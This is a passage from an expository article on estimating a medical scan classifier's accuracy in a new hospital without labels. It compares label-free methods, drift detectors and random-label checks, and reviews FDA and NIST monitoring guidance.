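| Drift of at most 0.05 | 77.25% to 87.25% | Yes |

Only the last range settles the question, and it does so because the administrators chose a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.10. More scans from B would not show which limit is right.

The administrators can report the smallest damaging drift, 0.0725, instead of choosing a limit. Doctors who know both hospitals can then judge whether the illness rate among patients with the same scan result could differ that much between the two.

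## How far can a label-free accuracy figure be trusted in practice?

Administrators who can't agree on how much drift to allow may look at a method's track record instead. If its estimates were close to the true accuracy on many earlier shifts, the administrators might expect the same for hospital B.

### Errors on benchmarks

Label-free estimates are often close to the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues tested average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs above a confidence threshold set on source data. Their targets included blurred and noisy photographs, newly collected versions of standard image sets, satellite images and product reviews. ATC's average estimation error was below 6 percentage points on nearly all of these and below 2 on a few.

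Errors were larger when a familiar class contained new kinds of members, such as dog breeds absent from the training photographs. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four sets of classes.

| Set of classes | ATC, familiar kinds | ATC, new kinds | Difference of confidence, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| ENTITY-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 25.4 |
| LIVING-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 25.7 |
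| NONLIVING-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.3 |

A dog of an unfamiliar breed still has the label "dog", so the relation between image and label has hardly changed. The problem is a lack of overlap between the training and test images.

Labels from other shifts helped only partly. Garg and colleagues used labelled shifts of familiar kinds to fit a line that corrects the difference-of-confidence estimates. On new kinds of shift, the correction reduced the average error from 24 to 13 points, but ATC's error was 10 without correction.

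A more recent method learns from a much larger collection of labelled shifts. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network called MetaEvaluator to predict a model's accuracy from three distances between the model's outputs on its training data and its outputs on the target data. MetaEvaluator first adapts to each new model using labelled datasets from the collection, and then needs only unlabelled target inputs. Its average error was 3.8 points for image classifiers and 3.7 for models that turn questions into database queries. For models that return only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was 4.7.

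On the same three groups of tests, ATC's average error was between 17 and 18 points. It was 6.7 points in Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, and lower still on most of the shifts in the original paper. The tests used different models and shifts, and researchers testing a rival method may not get ATC's best performance. Still, the spread shows that a method's average error on one collection of shifts and models may not carry over to another.

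### What an average error supports

Suppose a method had an average error of 4 points on 100 earlier shifts. It might have been off by 2 points on 90 of them and by 22 points on the other 10. If the new shift is drawn at random from the same collection, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance of an error of 10 points or more is at most 4/10.

The individual errors are more useful than their average. Suppose the administrators had estimates and true accuracies for 19 other hospitals that had adopted A's classifier. If B is no more likely than any of the others to have the largest error of the 20, the chance that its error exceeds all 19 earlier ones is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any estimation method. But it requires B to be like a random draw from the same group of hospitals, which would be doubtful if B were the first to use a new kind of scanner.

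How far to trust the figure depends on how many separate shifts the method has been tried on, which may be much smaller than the number of test sets. MetaEvaluator was trained on 30,000 sets of 10,000 examples, but all were sampled from one artificially generated collection, so they provide much less evidence about a new hospital than data from 30,000 hospitals would.

### Which shifts occur in real data

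With target labels, researchers can measure how far the covariate shift assumption fails. If C is the covariate shift estimate, then

target accuracy − source accuracy = (C − source accuracy) + (target accuracy − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the changed inputs. The second, the average drift, is the effect of the changed relation between inputs and labels. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses this split for any penalty, then searches for subgroups where either effect is large. If label shift holds in hospital B, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. The changed inputs alone would raise it by 2.25 points, but the changed relation lowers it by 8.25 points.

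The average drift is also the error of the covariate shift estimate, so studies that split past accuracy drops this way show roughly how wrong that estimate would have been.

Liu, Wang and colleagues studied five sets of tabular data from the US census, traffic accidents and taxi journeys in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They compared the relation between inputs and labels in the source and target populations on a mix of inputs common in both, because the source has no labels for inputs that occur only in the target. In the table below, the fourth column is the product of the second and third. The last column shows how well source accuracy predicted target accuracy across many models, where 1 is a perfect linear fit.

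| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to changed relation | Points due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 | 0.19 |
| Residential moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 | 0.38 |
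| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the mix of ages within California, because most of the natural shifts involved a changed relation instead. The changed relation accounted for over half the fall in accuracy in 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) A later version of the study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, again found that this kind of shift was the most common.

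The 169 pairs are all cases where accuracy fell sharply, and most of the comparisons are between places, so these percentages don't measure how often covariate shift fails in general. In the table's one natural comparison over time, changes in the relation between inputs and labels hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on the largest demographic group in several popular datasets were close to the best possible for the smallest group, which suggests that the relation was similar in both groups.

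They suspect that missing information explains the pattern. Two people with the same census record may have different incomes because their local economies differ, which the record doesn't show. A photograph usually contains nearly everything needed to label it, so its label is less likely to change from one place to another. If this is right, good results on image benchmarks provide little reassurance about a classifier that uses patient or loan records. Medical scans may fall in between, since a diagnosis can depend on facts that the scan doesn't show.

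Other work on tabular data is consistent with this. *When Shift Happens* (2025) found covariate shift, label shift and changes in p(y|x) in eight datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission, diabetes and unemployment. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which uses 7,650 shifts between places, warns that source data may provide little information about the target when p(y|x) changes.

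### What input alarms can show

Many organisations monitor a deployed classifier by comparing new inputs with old ones and raising an alarm when they differ. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) that without labels they can detect a change only if it affects p(x), the distribution of inputs.

Alarms also go off when accuracy has barely changed. Suppose the flag rate fell from 60% to 59.8%. With a million scans from each period, a standard test would usually detect the difference, but under covariate shift the classifier's accuracy would change by only 0.025 points. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) notes that neither the presence nor the size of a change in inputs reliably indicates a change in p(y|x).

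*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with enough data, a single detector can find any change in p(x), whatever the distributions. No such universal detector exists for changes in p(y|x), even if every input has a label. When inputs are detailed enough never to repeat, the labels before and after a suspected change belong to different inputs, and small differences between those inputs could explain any difference in the labels. Detecting a change in p(y|x) therefore requires an assumption about how labels vary between similar inputs.

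Detecting a change in p(y|x) is a different task from detecting a change in accuracy. Under covariate shift, accuracy is higher in B than in A even though p(y|x) is the same. In an earlier example, accuracy was the same in two populations with different p(y|x).

In one experiment, each stream of data had one point where p(y|x) and the inputs changed together, and up to four where only the inputs changed. ShapeDD, a detector that uses only inputs, caught the joint change in 66% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. It also raised an average of 2.1 to 3.6 alarms per stream for changes in the inputs alone. Some detectors that used labels to track a model's errors did worse. On four of the six datasets, one of them raised more than five alarms per stream in the seven stretches where nothing had changed.

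Input alarms can still help decide when to collect labels. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes requesting labels after an alarm and using them to check whether the change is real. This reduces false alarms but can't catch a change that doesn't affect the inputs, so some labels also have to be collected on a fixed schedule.

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a detector that groups recent inputs into clusters. Experts label a few inputs from each cluster, at most about 1% of the data. CDSeer then spreads these labels to nearby inputs, trains a second model on them, and raises an alarm if the second model's predictions differ too often from the deployed model's. On a private dataset at the telecoms company Ericsson, its precision was 57% better than that of an earlier method, with 99% fewer labels. CDSeer can skip most of the labelling because it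 assumes that nearby inputs have similar labels.

### What a few random labels buy

Measuring accuracy directly takes fewer labels than many people expect. Choose n patients at random from B, find out whether each is ill, and let Â be the share whom the classifier got right. If A is the true accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for n gives n = log(40)/(2ε²). To estimate accuracy with 95% confidence, 185 random labels are enough to get within 10 points, 738 to get within 5, and 18,445 to get within 1. These numbers don't depend on how many patients B has or how B differs from A. They also hold for every possible accuracy, which makes them conservative. If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 185 labels is typically off by only about 3 points.

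If a classifier is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate from 75 random labels is off by 3.7 points on average, about the same as MetaEvaluator's benchmark error. An estimate from four random labels is off by 16 points on average, slightly less than ATC's error in the same tests.

If the administrators check 738 random patients and the classifier is right about 607 of them, or 82.25%, they can state with 95% confidence that its accuracy is between 77.25% and 87.25%. They got the same range earlier by assuming a drift of at most 0.05, but now they don't need any assumption about drift.

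Testing a specific assumption can take even fewer labels. Among B's flagged patients, 75% would be ill under covariate shift and 43% under label shift. If the administrators get diagnoses for 30 random flagged patients and choose covariate shift when at least 18 are ill, they will choose wrongly less than 5% of the time, whichever of the two assumptions holds. If neither holds, they will still choose one, whereas they could still estimate the accuracy from a random sample of all patients.

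Repeated checks need somewhat larger samples. If each of 12 monthly estimates has a 5% chance of being off by more than 10 points, and the months are independent, the chance that at least one is off by that much is 46%. Dividing the 5% equally among the months keeps the overall chance to at most 5% and raises the number of labels needed from 185 to 309 a month.

### When random labels are out of reach

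The calculation requires patients chosen at random, correct labels, and a population that stays the same while the labels arrive. *STUDD* (2021) notes that labels often arrive late or only in part. If B can confirm ten diagnoses a week, collecting 738 takes almost a year and a half. By then, the estimate may describe a mixture of past populations rather than the current one.

Selective labels cause a different problem. Suppose doctors at B order a confirming test only for flagged patients, and 43% of these turn out to be ill. Flagged patients make up 42% of the total, so they contribute 18 percentage points to the accuracy. Unflagged patients contribute between 0 and 58 points, so the accuracy could be from 18% to 76%. Testing more flagged patients wouldn't narrow this range, but testing a random sample of unflagged ones would.

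The experts who supply the labels sometimes disagree. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy can differ from the true accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, even with an unlimited sample. The experts may also disagree because they define the disease differently, in which case the administrators have to choose a definition before accuracy has a single meaning.

In such cases a label-free estimate may be the only figure available in time. Its users then need to know what it depends on.

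### Official guidance

US regulators are still deciding what to ask for. In a request for comment on AI medical devices, the FDA asks how organisations detect falling performance, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they balance automated monitoring with expert review. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) dates the request to 30 September 2025. The FDA states that the request is neither draft nor final guidance.

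The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime also covers monitoring after deployment. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to issue a final version, and that an official had said developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them. That would require labels from the intended population as a whole, but not necessarily from each hospital. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

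The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes nonbinding guidance from August 2025 on plans that let a manufacturer make agreed changes to an approved device without a new submission. These plans include performance requirements, and a manufacturer that checked these requirements without labels would rely on an assumption about how the data had shifted. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, asking for comments on how to monitor them after they reach the market.

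*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers monitoring outside medicine too. NIST says it held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature for the paper. Rao and colleagues quote practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. A summary by the consultancy iason lists detecting drift and collecting reliable labels among the difficulties the paper identifies.

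### What to report with the figure

Readers who are told that the classifier is "82% accurate in hospital B" also need to know the assumption behind the figure, the evidence for that assumption, how much drift would change the decision, and the result of any check with labels. If the evidence includes a benchmark, they need to know which shifts it covered.

Suppose the estimate for hospital B comes from 1,000 of A's records and 1,000 of B's scans, and the administrators will use the classifier only if it is at least 75% accurate. They could report the following.

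| What to state | Hospital B |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 82.25%, with a 95% margin of 2.4 points for sampling error only |
| Assumption | Patients with the same scan result are ill equally often in A and B |
| Evidence for it | Both hospitals use the same scanner and the same definition of the disease; B's scans cannot test the assumption |
| Drift that would change the decision | A fall of more than 7.25 points, on average, in the share of correct predictions among patients with the same scan result |
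| Labelled check | The classifier was right about 546 of 738 random patients, so its accuracy is between 69% and 79% with 95% confidence |

Here the labelled check contradicts the estimate, because the estimate is at least 79.8% even after allowing for its sampling margin. The administrators should discard the estimate, however plausible the assumption seemed. They still don't know whether the accuracy is at least 75%, but they can now find out by collecting more labels. If the true accuracy is 74%, they would need roughly 18,000 labels by Hoeffding's inequality, and fewer by a less cautious calculation.
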